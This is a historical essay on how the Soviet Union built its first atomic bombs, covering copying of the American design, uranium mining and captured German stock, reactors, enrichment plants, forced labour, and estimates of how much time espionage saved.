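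Kapitsa's argument is stronger against copying the American plants than against copying the bomb. Design had been a small part of the American cost, so an original Soviet design could not have saved much, and it might have failed its test and wasted scarce plutonium.

Khariton supported copying because relations with the United States were getting worse and he wanted to start with a bomb he already knew would work. He and Smirnov later wrote that any other decision would have been "simply flippant". Shamberg says that Stalin and his aides wanted a copy because they did not trust Soviet scientists to produce an original design.

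The scientists also had to think of their own safety. Veterans of the project told a story that Beria kept a list of the participants, grouped by importance. In the story, the leading group would receive the country's highest civilian honor if the test succeeded and be shot if it failed. The story may not be true, but people who believed it would have preferred a tested design.

It is unclear when the Soviet leadership decided to copy the American design. Kapitsa's letter implies that copying was already the policy in November 1945. But Khariton and Smirnov say the decision came after specialists at the new weapons laboratory had established that the information was authentic. That laboratory did not begin research until 1947. The leadership probably adopted the American design as its plan in 1945, with the physicists committing fully to it once their own results agreed with it.

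### The work at KB-11

On 9 April 1946 the Council of Ministers turned a section of Laboratory No. 2 into a separate design bureau, known by its Russian initials as KB-11 and later as Arzamas-16. Pavel Zernov, a deputy minister in the machine-building industry, became its director and Khariton its chief designer. Stalin wanted the bureau near Moscow but no closer than 400 kilometers. The government chose Sarov, a town of about 3,000 people with a former monastery and a small munitions factory. Zernov and Khariton first had to build laboratories and housing and bring in equipment. Research began in the spring of 1947.

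By then they were already badly behind schedule. In June 1946 the government had given KB-11 about a year to design the main parts of two bombs, the plutonium bomb RDS-1 and a uranium bomb. The table traces the schedule for RDS-1, based on the decrees that Shamberg describes.

| Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Design the main parts | 1 July 1947 | Missed |
| Build trial models | 1 September 1947 | Missed |
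| Present the bomb for testing | 1 March 1949, set in February 1948 | Designers solved the last design problems by January 1949; the test took place on 29 August |

When the government postponed the deadlines in February 1948, it blamed the novelty of the work and unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties. Soviet planners often set impossible deadlines, so the delay is only a rough measure of those difficulties. Still, KB-11 took until January 1949 to finish a design that its leaders had seen in 1945, which suggests that the planners had overestimated how much work the American documents would save them.

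Much of the remaining work depended on practice. KB-11 set up ten laboratories, including ones for physics, metallurgy and quality control. Institutes and factories in the munitions, aircraft, armaments and communications industries took on other parts of the bomb. Explosives were one of the main problems, because an implosion bomb needs charges that perform the same way every time. A document can describe the charge, but its makers have to learn to produce it consistently, and they check their work by firing test charges and measuring the results.

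The electronics were also difficult. Los Alamos had struggled with its detonators for months before making progress in late 1944. If Shamberg is right that the Soviet designers had no intelligence on detonation, they had to solve this problem themselves.

The spies were probably least able to help with metallurgy. None of the four known spies at Los Alamos seems to have belonged to its largest division, which worked on chemistry and metallurgy. Fuchs knew some of the division's results from meetings, but as a theorist he could hardly have explained from experience how to shape plutonium, which no Soviet worker had yet handled in quantity.

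From January to August 1949, KB-11 ran a large program of tests on the bomb and its parts. At the test range near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, builders put up 44 structures for recording instruments, along with houses and a railway bridge as targets. After the bomb went off, Beria telephoned Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched an American test at Bikini Atoll in 1946, and asked whether the two explosions looked the same.

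### The Soviet team's own design

KB-11 had not abandoned its original design. Copying the American bomb slowed the work down, according to Khariton and Smirnov, but experiments began in the spring of 1948. A year later Zeldovich and three colleagues reported calculations and measurements showing that the Soviet design was better than the American one. The team tested it on 24 September 1951. It weighed a little over half as much as RDS-1 and was twice as powerful. (Shamberg calls it a uranium bomb, but it used plutonium. The mistake probably arose because it had the same name, RDS-2, as the uranium bomb planned in 1946.)

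The 1951 test is the best evidence that Soviet physicists could design a bomb of their own. It slightly overstates their ability, because their 1951 design is being compared with an American one from 1945. The date is also weak evidence of when they would have succeeded without spies. By 1951 they had learned much from building RDS-1, which would have made the second bomb easier. But without an American design to copy, they would have started their own experiments much earlier. If design work were the only constraint, they might have finished before or after 1951.

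The copy gave Stalin an early test but few usable weapons. Khariton suggested to Higgins that a shortage of plutonium left the country with no bombs between the two tests. Shamberg says instead that KB-11 produced the first additional copies of RDS-1 in 1950, but stored them in pieces and did not deliver them to the armed forces.

### The dispute over credit

The Soviet government kept the spies' contribution secret for more than 40 years. When the Soviet Union collapsed, retired intelligence officers claimed the credit. Two of them, Leonid Kvasnikov and Pavel Sudoplatov, said that Soviet nuclear weapons were mainly the result of espionage. Sudoplatov had run the office that processed atomic intelligence in 1945 and 1946. Khariton and Smirnov point out that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had kept no historical record of its project. Much of the argument therefore rested on memory.

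Khariton and Smirnov answered the officers in a lecture at the Kurchatov Institute, the former Laboratory No. 2. *Soviet scientists speak out*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarizes their case, which begins with the achievements of Soviet nuclear physics before 1941. They argued that intelligence could produce nothing without trained people to use it and an industry to supply them. *Dividing the glory of the fathers*, in the same issue, does not take sides but includes new material from an intelligence colonel, Vladimir Barkovsky.

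The intelligence veterans' strongest argument was that spies had saved the project time and money. Alexander Feklisov, Fuchs's Soviet contact in Britain after the war, recalled Fuchs saying that Soviet scientists could build a bomb without foreign help and that he only wanted to save them time and resources. Khariton did not deny that the spies had helped, and he said publicly in 1992 that the first Soviet bomb was a replica of the American one. He was angrier about the claim that the Soviet hydrogen bomb also came from espionage, because, he said, the American information on that weapon had been wrong.

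The veterans' bolder claims have held up badly. Sudoplatov's memoir accused Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and other famous physicists of knowingly passing secrets to Moscow. It also said that Bohr's advice had been essential to starting the first Soviet reactor, but the 1945 record of the conversation with Bohr, which surfaced two months after the memoir, contradicts this. Other intelligence memoirs described a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus". Klehr and Haynes conclude that Soviet or Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive.

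The historian Vladislav Zubok, also writing for the Cold War International History Project, attributes some of the errors to how Stalin and Beria divided up the information. The officers knew the sources but understood little of the physics and knew very little about the work at home. On the scientific side, most of KB-11's staff had never seen the intelligence, so they could honestly remember the design as their own.

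Each side's admissions against its own interest are therefore more reliable than its other claims. Khariton had good reason to present RDS-1 as an original design, but he admitted it was a copy. The Russian foreign intelligence service had reason to exaggerate its part, yet in May 1994 it said espionage had played "only a subsidiary role". Its deputy head, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, added that nobody could copy an atomic bomb just by looking at one, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*. The service also had a motive to play down its role, because it was trying to calm the scandal over Bohr. But Trubnikov's point fits the record at KB-11, which needed more than three years to turn the American design into a bomb it could test.

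## Soviet uranium, reactors and enrichment plants

While KB-11 worked on the bomb, a much larger part of the project was trying to make plutonium for it. This took mines, a factory for very pure uranium metal, a production reactor and a chemical separation plant. In the spring of 1945 the Soviet Union had none of these on the scale it needed. By August 1949 it had made enough plutonium for one bomb.

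Soviet spies reported on most of this work. In July 1943 Kurchatov listed 237 American reports he had analyzed. According to Shamberg, 55 dealt with the chemistry of uranium, 29 with graphite reactors and 29 with gaseous diffusion, but only 10 with a uranium bomb. Los Alamos had opened just three months earlier, so there was still little design work to steal. Kurchatov therefore knew a good deal about how the Americans meant to make fissile material before the Soviet Union was producing any significant amount of uranium.

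### Too little ore

A prospector looking for copper found Russia's first uranium deposit in 1899, in what is now Kyrgyzstan. The mine's early owners wanted the radium in the ore and treated the uranium as waste (Mellor 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*). The mine closed in 1936 after miners struck groundwater. The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and his pupils kept asking for money to look for more deposits, but the government wanted a practical use for uranium first, and the scientists needed more uranium to find one. At the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tons.

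In November 1942 the State Defense Committee ordered the creation of a uranium industry. Geologists searched Central Asia through 1943 and 1944 and found no new deposits. Mellor describes the search as large-scale and Shamberg describes it as very limited, but they agree that the known ores were hard to exploit. On 2 April 1945 the mines had 565 workers, including construction workers. The mines had no roads or housing, and donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore along mountain paths in the Pamirs.

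In early 1943 the Soviet Union also ordered uranium from the United States through Lend-Lease, the American program of wartime aid. General Groves let the order through because refusing it would have hinted at the American bomb project, and because he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. The shipment came to 10 kilograms of uranium metal and 300 kilograms of uranium compounds, according to Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*. In May 1945 Kurchatov had seven tons of uranium oxide, but his experimental reactor alone would need about 50 tons of pure uranium metal.

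### The uranium found in Germany

On 3 May 1945, the day after Berlin surrendered, a Soviet search team arrived in the city, led by Avraamy Zavenyagin, the NKVD general in charge of the uranium mines. Nearly 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany that spring, when Laboratory No. 2 employed fewer than 100 people. Khariton and the physicist Isaak Kikoin, dressed as NKVD colonels, searched for uranium.

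Khariton and Kikoin learned from the records of a Berlin factory that a German firm had shipped several hundred tons of uranium. Military counterintelligence officers interrogated one of the firm's managers, who said it was in a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, half of them in the Soviet zone. In the tenth one they searched, Khariton and Kikoin found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a leather tannery. Another Soviet group had meanwhile found nearly 100 tons at the bombed factory of the Auer company, which had made uranium metal for the German project.

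Shamberg puts the total at about 100 tons of uranium compounds. Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that it was 300 tons, and Oleynikov accepts his figure. Shamberg's number may cover only one of the two finds. Kurchatov's is probably more reliable, since he was planning his reactors around this stock. The experimental reactor took about 45 tons of uranium and the first production reactor took between 120 and 150 tons. A stock of 300 tons could fill both, but 100 tons would have run out partway through the second.

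Khariton later recalled Kurchatov saying that the German uranium had saved the project a year. The time saved came from material rather than information, and the Soviet army made it possible.

### Mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe

The mines grew quickly once the project had priority. In May 1945 the government created Combine No. 6 to run the Central Asian deposits, some of them 450 kilometers from its headquarters. By the start of 1950 the combine employed more than 18,000 people. The NKVD sent prisoners from its labor camps to work in mines and mills that had previously used ordinary workers. The ore was so poor that in 1947 the combine processed 176,600 tons to obtain 66 tons of uranium, about 2,700 tons of ore for each ton of uranium.

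The Soviet Union got far more uranium from the countries its army had occupied. It set up mining enterprises in eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland, and they soon produced most of its supply. The table gives Shamberg's figures for the tons of uranium in the ore and concentrate.

| Year | Central Asia | Eastern Europe | Share from Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | not given | 60 | |
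| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 76% |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 77% |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 83% |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 86% |

Foreign intelligence is not known to have helped the Soviet Union find uranium. Soviet geologists had to find the Central Asian ore themselves, and the mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia were already famous for their radium.

We can also use these figures to check Kurchatov's estimate of a year. The mines of Eastern Europe delivered 60 tons in 1946, apparently enough for the experimental reactor, but the Soviet Union did not open a workshop for refining rich imported ore until the first half of 1947, and it began refining its own poorer ore only that year. Without the German stock, the experimental reactor would probably have started in the second half of 1947 instead of December 1946, a delay of six months to a year. The production reactor depended less on German uranium. By the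 end of 1947 the mines had delivered a total of about 335 tons, more than the two reactors held together, though some of it had not yet been refined.

### Pure metal and pure graphite

A reactor running on natural uranium has few neutrons to spare, so even traces of some impurities can stop the chain reaction. Soviet metallurgists made their first ingot of pure uranium, weighing just over a kilogram, in late 1944. The job of making 50 tons went to Plant No. 12, a former munitions factory at Elektrostal near Moscow.

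Much of the plant's early equipment and expertise came from Germany. In May 1945 two Soviet physicists in NKVD uniform found Nikolaus Riehl, the chief scientist of the Auer company, in a village west of Berlin and asked him to join them for a few days of discussions. Riehl wrote that "the few days lasted for 10 years." Soviet troops dismantled Auer's factories and sent the machinery to Elektrostal, where Riehl led a group of 14 German specialists. They started with the methods they had used in Germany.

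Those methods were slow. Riehl read about a better way of purifying uranium in the Russian translation of the Smyth Report, and two members of the group had it ready for use by June 1946. This is the best-documented case on the plutonium route of foreign information speeding up production. The Smyth Report described the method only briefly, but Riehl's colleagues had years of experience with uranium and could work out the rest. The origin of another improvement, a switch to a different uranium compound, is less certain. A Soviet scientist suggested it without telling Riehl where the idea came from, and Riehl assumed that it came from spies. According to other accounts, a Moscow institute had been testing it since 1944.

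The factory also needed very pure calcium, which the Soviet Union could not yet make in quantity, so aircraft brought it from a plant at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany. By January 1947, American and British intelligence knew that the Soviets had ordered 30 tons a month. American firms then made three to five tons a year for purposes other than atomic energy. The United States had already restricted exports of vacuum pumps, and it now stopped shipments of pumps and special steel to the Soviet zone. Lowenhaupt, who worked on the case as an American intelligence analyst, doubts in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that this slowed the Soviet project much, though he thinks it forced Soviet industry to make a wider range of goods.

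In November 1946, a month before the experimental reactor started, tests at Elektrostal found that the uranium contained nearly 100 times the permitted amount of boron, which absorbs neutrons. Investigators suspected the German calcium and then a batch of graphite from a Moscow factory. Riehl's explanation was that Auer had stored its uranium oxide in a shed that once held boric acid, and zealous NKVD officers had swept up the dirt on the floor along with the oxide. If Riehl was right, only a former Auer employee was likely to know the cause.

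Soviet writers have boasted that their country solved the problem of making uranium metal in six months, from June to November 1946, compared with 23 months in the United States. The comparison ignores Soviet work from 1944 onward. The short time also reflects the help the plant had, since it began with German scientists, German machines and a published American method.

Graphite, the moderator, had to be just as pure. The Moscow Electrode Plant had to change its process and replace all its equipment before it began making graphite of the right quality in August 1945. Intelligence confirmed that the Americans were using graphite, which helped Kurchatov avoid the German mistake over it, but he might well have chosen it anyway, since Soviet physicists had considered carbon before the war. The plant seems to have worked out how to make sufficiently pure graphite without foreign help.

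Even so, the Special Committee hedged in December 1945 by creating a separate laboratory for heavy-water reactors, which needed 10 to 15 times less uranium. The laboratory completed its first experimental reactor in April 1949, too late to contribute to the first bomb. German chemists helped design a heavy-water plant at Norilsk, in the far north, but it did not start until 1952 and never ran well.

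### F-1, the experimental reactor

Kurchatov's team assembled the experimental reactor F-1 at Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow. It contained 45 tons of uranium in more than 30,000 pieces and about 400 tons of graphite. Kurchatov started it on 25 December 1946, achieving Europe's first self-sustaining chain reaction four years after Fermi's in Chicago, and Stalin ordered complete secrecy.

F-1 was too small to make enough plutonium for a bomb, but the team used it to test the uranium and graphite for the production reactor and to work out that reactor's size and controls. It also made the first tiny samples of plutonium for the chemists designing the separation plant. Pervukhin wrote that F-1 gave everyone on the project confidence that they were on the right course. By then they had known for more than a year that the American reactors worked, so his remark suggests that this knowledge had not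 removed all doubt about their own materials and calculations.

Intelligence probably shortened the work on F-1 by narrowing the choices, but the reactor's start date seems to have depended on materials. Kurchatov had set the requirements for the uranium metal in November 1944, and F-1 started within weeks after Elektrostal finished supplying it.

### The production reactor at Chelyabinsk-40

The government decided in 1946 to build a plutonium complex in the southern Urals, with a closed city called Chelyabinsk-40. The complex would have a production reactor, a chemical plant to separate the plutonium, and a metallurgical plant to shape it. About 45,000 people worked on the construction in 1947 and 1948, most of them prisoners. Some Western accounts give 70,000. Kurchatov and Vannikov, the head of the First Chief Directorate, lived next to the site for more than a year.

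Nikolai Dollezhal, who ran an institute for chemical machinery, began designing the reactor in March 1946, nine months before F-1 started. Groves had taken the same risk at Hanford, but Dollezhal's was smaller because he knew a large graphite reactor could work. Beria wanted a close copy of the American reactor, but the Soviet engineers persuaded him to let them load the fuel vertically instead of from the side, as the Americans had. This suggests they used the American information selectively and did much of the detailed design themselves.

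The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 10 June 1948 and reached full power 12 days later. Then the aluminum tubes that held the fuel began to corrode, uranium rods swelled and jammed, and cooling water leaked into the graphite. After each leak the operators had to stop the reactor for up to ten hours to dry it out. By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that the operators shut the reactor down to replace every tube. It restarted on 26 March, according to *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov 2011).

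The most dangerous surprise at Hanford had been the "poisoning" effect, which Soviet engineers could read about in the Smyth Report. But the faults at Chelyabinsk-40 came from how particular batches of aluminum and uranium behaved after months of heat, water and radiation, which the engineers could learn only by running the reactor.

The shutdown halted production for more than two months, but it may not have delayed the first bomb by that much. Diakov estimates that the reactor made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948 and 19 kilograms in all of 1949. Much of the plutonium for the first bomb was therefore probably already in the fuel when the reactor stopped, though it still had to be chemically separated.

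### Extracting the plutonium

Only about one part in 10,000 of the uranium had become plutonium when it left the reactor. The Radium Institute in Leningrad, under the chemist Vitaly Khlopin, devised the process for separating the plutonium, working at first with milligrams. Builders began work on the separation plant in December 1946. It started up at the end of 1948 and delivered its first product in February 1949.

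The spies seem to have helped least with plutonium extraction. The American official accounts had left out most of the difficult chemistry, and in 1943 only 14 of Kurchatov's 237 reports dealt with plutonium and the neighboring element neptunium. German specialists played no part in developing the process, since a group under the chemist Max Vollmer joined the research only after it was settled. The Soviet chemists did not get the process right at once, and the plant's managers later replaced its most complicated department.

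Workers at the metallurgical plant produced the first piece of plutonium metal, weighing 8.7 grams, on 14 April 1949 according to Shamberg, or 16 April according to Diakov. They finished the plutonium parts for RDS-1 in early August. KB-11 had solved its last design problems in January and used the seven months in between for tests, but without the plutonium it could not have exploded the bomb much sooner.

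### Accidents and radiation

Working at this speed harmed the operators' health. During the repairs of early 1949, workers pulled thousands of damaged fuel elements out of the reactor, sometimes handling them directly. Some suffered burns and radiation sickness, and some needed amputations. Kurchatov joined in and received a dangerous dose, which very likely contributed to his declining health from 1950 onward. He died in 1960, aged 57.

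The official history of the complex records three accidents in four decades, but the historian Kate Brown argues that accidents were a constant part of plutonium production from its first day. She writes that managers saved money on training, facilities and worker safety, while security officers kept workers ignorant of what the materials could do to them. The managers also saved money on radiation monitoring, so the records of individual doses from these years are probably incomplete.

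Some of this harm resulted from haste. Training operators, monitoring them properly and stopping work after each accident would have slowed plutonium production. Comparisons of how fast different countries built a bomb rarely allow for this.

### Why enriched uranium came two years later

The Soviet Union pursued enrichment alongside reactors, under the same leaders and with help from the same spies. In 1943, Kurchatov had as many reports on gaseous diffusion as on graphite reactors. Fuchs had worked on the theory of the American diffusion plant, and Oleynikov says that Soviet intelligence obtained blueprints of it. The Smyth Report then described the method publicly. Construction of the Soviet plant, near Sverdlovsk in the Urals, began in the winter of 1945–46, earlier than at Chelyabinsk-40. Yet no Soviet bomb contained enriched uranium until October 1951.

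Foreign information settled the choice of enrichment method. Soviet physicists had favored centrifuges before the war, but they moved to diffusion because they knew it worked in the United States. This spared them a long comparison of methods but committed them to an enormous plant. The first, D-1, had more than 6,000 machines connected in series, so the product would reach the end only if nearly all of them worked at once.

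The construction workers, 7,000 of them prisoners, lived in wooden barracks and did most of the early work by hand. A prisoner who exceeded the daily quota by enough could have that day counted as three days of the sentence. Machinery began to arrive in 1947, but most came in 1948 and 1949.

When operators started the first groups of machines in 1948, almost no enriched gas reached the far end. Bearings failed because their makers had not left room for them to expand when warm. Compressors leaked, and the operators had to replace nearly 5,000 of them. Moist air got in and reacted with the uranium gas, which turned to powder and stuck to the inside of the machines. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* reports that Soviet buyers in the United States had tried in June 1947 to purchase leak detectors of the kind used in the American enrichment plants. The planners evidently knew that leaks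 would matter, but they still lacked factories that could make thousands of airtight compressors.

Beria visited the plant and gave its managers three months to fix it. He told them to "prepare rusks", meaning dried bread for prison. He also called in leading chemists, whose proposals led to new motors, replacement machinery and a supply of dry air. Even with these changes, D-1 could enrich uranium to only 75 percent, too low for the planned bomb.

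The electromagnetic method made up the difference. Lev Artsimovich, a Soviet physicist, had built a separator with a magnet weighing 6,000 tons. It used a great deal of power, lost much of the uranium and produced little, so it could not replace the diffusion plant. But it could take the 75 percent material and raise it above 90 percent, much as the Americans had combined methods at Oak Ridge. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb containing enriched uranium on 18 October 1951, almost 26 months after RDS-1. (Shamberg says this was the second Soviet test, but it was the third.)

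This case is imperfect evidence about the value of intelligence, because Kurchatov had chosen plutonium for the first bomb, which gave that route priority for people and equipment, and enrichment became less urgent once RDS-1 had worked. Still, the breakdowns at D-1 look much like those the Americans had suffered at Oak Ridge. Knowing that such a plant could run helped the Soviet engineers, but they still had to learn to make its parts. By Shamberg's dates, Britain did not master diffusion until 1956 and France did not until 1967. The Soviet government nevertheless stayed with the method. It built four large enrichment plants between 1949 and 1963, all of which used diffusion at first, according to *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011).

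### What the German specialists contributed

About 300 German specialists and skilled workers were in the Soviet Union by the end of 1948. Some had volunteered, often to escape hunger at home, and others had little choice. None of the Germans took part in designing the bomb. Two institutes near Sukhumi on the Black Sea worked on enrichment, one under the inventor Manfred von Ardenne and the other under Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who had separated isotopes by diffusion in 1932. Von Ardenne wrote that Beria had first asked him to build the bomb. He feared that anyone who did so would never be allowed home, so he offered to work on enrichment instead.

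Accounts differ over how much the German specialists did for the diffusion plant. Shamberg writes that they spent a couple of days there, were astounded by its scale and could not help. Oleynikov says that Hertz and two colleagues stayed for more than a month from October 1948, and credits one of them, the chemist Peter Thiessen, with jointly proposing a treatment that protected the machines against corrosion. Oleynikov's version is more convincing because the Soviet government gave Thiessen a first-class Stalin Prize in 1951, and because Shamberg relied on Petrosyants, the Soviet official who had made exaggerated claims about the pre-war work.

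The Sukhumi groups also designed better barriers for the diffusion machines. Soviet industry could not draw nickel wire fine enough for one of the designs, so the project ordered the mesh from Berlin. The improved barriers came too late for D-1 and went into the second diffusion plant instead. Another group at Sukhumi developed a light centrifuge, which mattered much more in later decades and in other countries.

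The German contribution to the first bomb was therefore mainly Riehl's uranium metal, along with the captured ore, calcium and instruments. Soviet laboratories relied for years on German oscilloscopes, calculating machines and electronic parts. Oleynikov concludes that German resources saved the Soviet Union up to five years. That seems too high for the specialists and the captured stock alone, since Kurchatov credited the stock with saving one year. The estimate is more plausible if it includes the mines of eastern Germany, but then the Soviet Union would have faced the full five-year delay only if it had lost those mines too.

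### Labor and money

Combine No. 6 had more than 18,000 employees at the start of 1950, about 45,000 people worked on the construction of Chelyabinsk-40 in 1947 and 1948, the uranium factory at Elektrostal had nearly 10,000 workers by 1950, and 7,000 prisoners helped to build the diffusion plant. These figures add up to about 80,000, but they come from different years, so the total is not a peak. But it leaves out the mines of Eastern Europe, which produced most of the uranium, as well as KB-11 and hundreds of institutes and factories. The whole Soviet workforce was probably at least comparable to the Manhattan Project's peak of about 125,000 people.

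The cost is much harder to compare, because the Soviet state set its own prices and used prisoners for much of the construction. A total in rubles would be a poor measure of the real burden. Foreign spending was small. Lowenhaupt identified about three million dollars' worth of American goods that Soviet buyers had apparently bought for the project, including machinery for a plant to extract radium from uranium waste. The larger burden was what the country went without. Mellor reports that uranium from the Central Asian ores cost ten times as much to extract as other metals, and the government mined hundreds of thousands of tons of that ore every year while it was rebuilding its cities after the war.

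### The pace compared with the American one

The Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its first experimental reactor to its first test, almost the same as the United States, which took between 31 and 32 months, from December 1942 to July 1945. The Soviet Union reached its first production reactor about four months faster than the Americans had, but took about five months longer to get from there to the test. The Americans soon had three reactors running at Hanford, while the Soviet project depended on one that kept leaking.

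American intelligence analysts had assumed a similar pace. In June 1947 they estimated that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before January 1950, assuming that it had just reached the stage of a small experimental reactor and would then move as fast as the Manhattan Project. They were right about the pace, but F-1 had already been running for five months. Lowenhaupt later blamed overconfidence, writing that nobody had considered that the Russians might have full engineering information, or more uranium than the analysts thought.

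The Soviet Union took as long as the United States to build its plants, but the information may still have helped. The Soviet Union had a weaker economy and had just lost much of its industry to the war, so without help it would probably have been slower. The Americans, however, had to invent most of the methods as they went. The information may have roughly made up for the weaker Soviet industry.

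| Step | Date | Effect of foreign information |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | 565 workers in April 1945; 275 tons of uranium from all mines in 1947 | None known |
| Captured German uranium | May and June 1945 | Material, not information; saved perhaps six months to a year |
| Pure graphite | Production from August 1945 | Confirmed the choice of graphite; no known help in making it |
| Uranium metal in quantity | June to November 1946 | Shortened by the Smyth Report and German specialists |
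| F-1 | 25 December 1946 | Probably shortened the research; materials set the date |
| Production reactor | Started 10 June 1948; stopped from January to 26 March 1949 | Made an early start less risky and warned of poisoning; no known help with the leaks |
| Separation plant | Started at the end of 1948; first product in February 1949 | None known |
| First plutonium metal | 14 or 16 April 1949 | None known |
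| Plutonium parts for RDS-1 | Early August 1949 | None known for the metalworking |
| Test of RDS-1 | 29 August 1949 | Followed the stolen design |
| Diffusion plant D-1 | First machines started in 1948; still short of weapon grade in 1950 | Settled the choice of method; did not prevent the breakdowns |
| First bomb with enriched uranium | 18 October 1951 | Date depended mainly on the enrichment plants |

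## How many years espionage saved the Soviet Union

By most published estimates, espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. That range dates from 1950 and has changed little since, although most of what historians know about the Soviet project emerged decades later. Nobody seems to have derived the range from a full timetable of Soviet design and production.

### The estimates and their reasoning

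Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave one of the first estimates in November 1950, when he told an American magazine that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". That is good reason to think Fuchs's information was valuable, but it does not explain why the gain was one or two years rather than six months or five years. In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw Dean's agency, estimated that several spies together had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. Dean and the committee knew the American program well, but the United States had no agents in the Soviet Union who could have told them when Soviet plants began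 making plutonium.

Holloway had far better evidence. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he wrote that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. He pointed to the country's strong physicists and radiochemists and its competent engineers. Their ability makes a ten-year delay hard to believe, but it does not establish that the delay would have been two or three years. A 1995 Carnegie Corporation of New York article about the book reports his view more loosely, as a saving of months or even years. In his 2018 interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he said only that the work would have gone more slowly.

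The historian Richard Rhodes gives the estimate most closely tied to specific dates. Ord reports that Rhodes put the saving at two years, mainly because Kurchatov learned of the plutonium route in March 1943, 29 months before the Americans made it public in August 1945. Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate and says that nobody can know for sure. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that spies had saved about two years "according to some estimates". Some later writers have probably repeated the range without testing it.

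### What the stolen design saved

On the simple model of a follower program, a stolen bomb design saves time only if the program's own design would have been ready after the fissile material. KB-11 solved its last design problems in January 1949, but Soviet workers did not finish the plutonium parts for RDS-1 until early August, about three weeks before the test. The test therefore had to wait for the plutonium, and the stolen design saved only as much time as an unaided design would have taken beyond early August. A design finished a few months later might not have delayed the test, but the slack was less than the seven months between January and August because KB-11 used that time to test the bomb's parts.

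The bomb that the Soviet team designed itself gives some idea of how late an unaided design would have been. KB-11 tested it on 24 September 1951, almost 25 months after RDS-1, but copying the American bomb had delayed work on this design. Experiments on it began only in the spring of 1948, a year after KB-11 started research, and the test followed about 41 months later. If KB-11 had started on its own design in the spring of 1947 and worked at the same pace, it would have tested a bomb around September 1950, a year after RDS-1.

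The pace could be too slow, because the designers were working on two bombs at once and had less reason to hurry after August 1949, or too fast, because their experience with RDS-1 helped them.

The calculation also assumes that the Soviet physicists would have known from the start that a plutonium bomb needs implosion. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin calls this the crucial piece of information from Fuchs and Hall. The Smyth Report had left it out. Implosion is necessary because plutonium fissions spontaneously, a problem that Holloway says was totally new to the Soviet physicists.

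Soviet physicists might have discovered the spontaneous fission in reactor-made plutonium themselves, using the first tiny samples from F-1, the experimental reactor that started in December 1946. Two of them had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium, so they would have known what to look for. In a worse case, they would have found out only when the separation plant delivered its first product in February 1949. Even with the American design, KB-11 had needed about 21 months to get from its first research to the last design problem. If it had needed another 21 months from February 1949, it would have reached that stage in November 1950 and finished a further seven months of testing in June 1951.

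| Without the stolen design | First test | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided design ready by early August 1949 | August 1949 | None |
| Own design started in spring 1947, at the pace of the 1951 bomb | About September 1950 | About 1 year |
| Need for implosion discovered in February 1949 | November 1950 to June 1951 | 15 to 22 months |

These dates are rough, and they assume plutonium production would have gone ahead unchanged. The first row seems unlikely, since KB-11 had little time to spare even with the American design.

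Even if Soviet designers had never made implosion work, the first test would probably have come no more than about three years late, because they could have built a uranium gun-type bomb, which does not need implosion. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the first Soviet bomb would have been of this type if the country had obtained highly enriched uranium earlier. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb containing enriched uranium in October 1951. A gun-type bomb needs more uranium than an implosion bomb, so it might have had to wait until 1952.

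A late design would also have delayed the first test more than the arsenal. The reactor and the separation plant would have gone on making plutonium while the designers caught up. In August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded the only bomb it had. If it had first tested a bomb in late 1950, it would have had more than another year's plutonium to make into bombs.

### What spies saved in production

Kurchatov also learned from intelligence which ways of making fissile material were worth trying. The effect of this is hard to separate from that of the Smyth Report, which the Americans published on 12 August 1945, eight days before Stalin signed the decree that began the crash program. Even without spies, the program would have had that information from the start. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that the authorities had cleared for release only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within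 one to two years. By that standard, publication might have saved the Soviet Union as much time as espionage did. But Barton Bernstein, reviewing Gordin's book in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), thinks it is still unclear how much the Smyth Report sped up the Soviet bomb.

In production, therefore, the spies deserve credit mainly for the work that Kurchatov's team did before August 1945 because of the secret reports, and for details that the Smyth Report left out. This weakens Rhodes's argument, because his 29 months fall almost entirely in the period when Laboratory No. 2 had about a hundred employees or fewer and very little uranium. Kurchatov knew about plutonium two years early, but for most of that time he could not use the knowledge to build anything.

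The early start did produce some results, notably pure graphite from August 1945. But the F-1 reactor still had to wait for uranium until November 1946. Getting the graphite a year later might have delayed the reactor by some months, but hardly by two years.

Espionage may have saved more time indirectly, by helping the Soviet Union get German uranium. Ord lists a February 1945 report, probably from Donald Maclean, that the United States and Britain were cornering the world supply. Three months later Khariton and Kikoin were searching Germany for uranium. They could go so soon because the Soviet Union already had a nuclear project, which foreign intelligence had helped to start. Without that project, the search might not have begun until after Hiroshima. The uranium lay in the Soviet zone, so a later search would probably still have found it, but the experimental reactor might have started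 some months later than it did.

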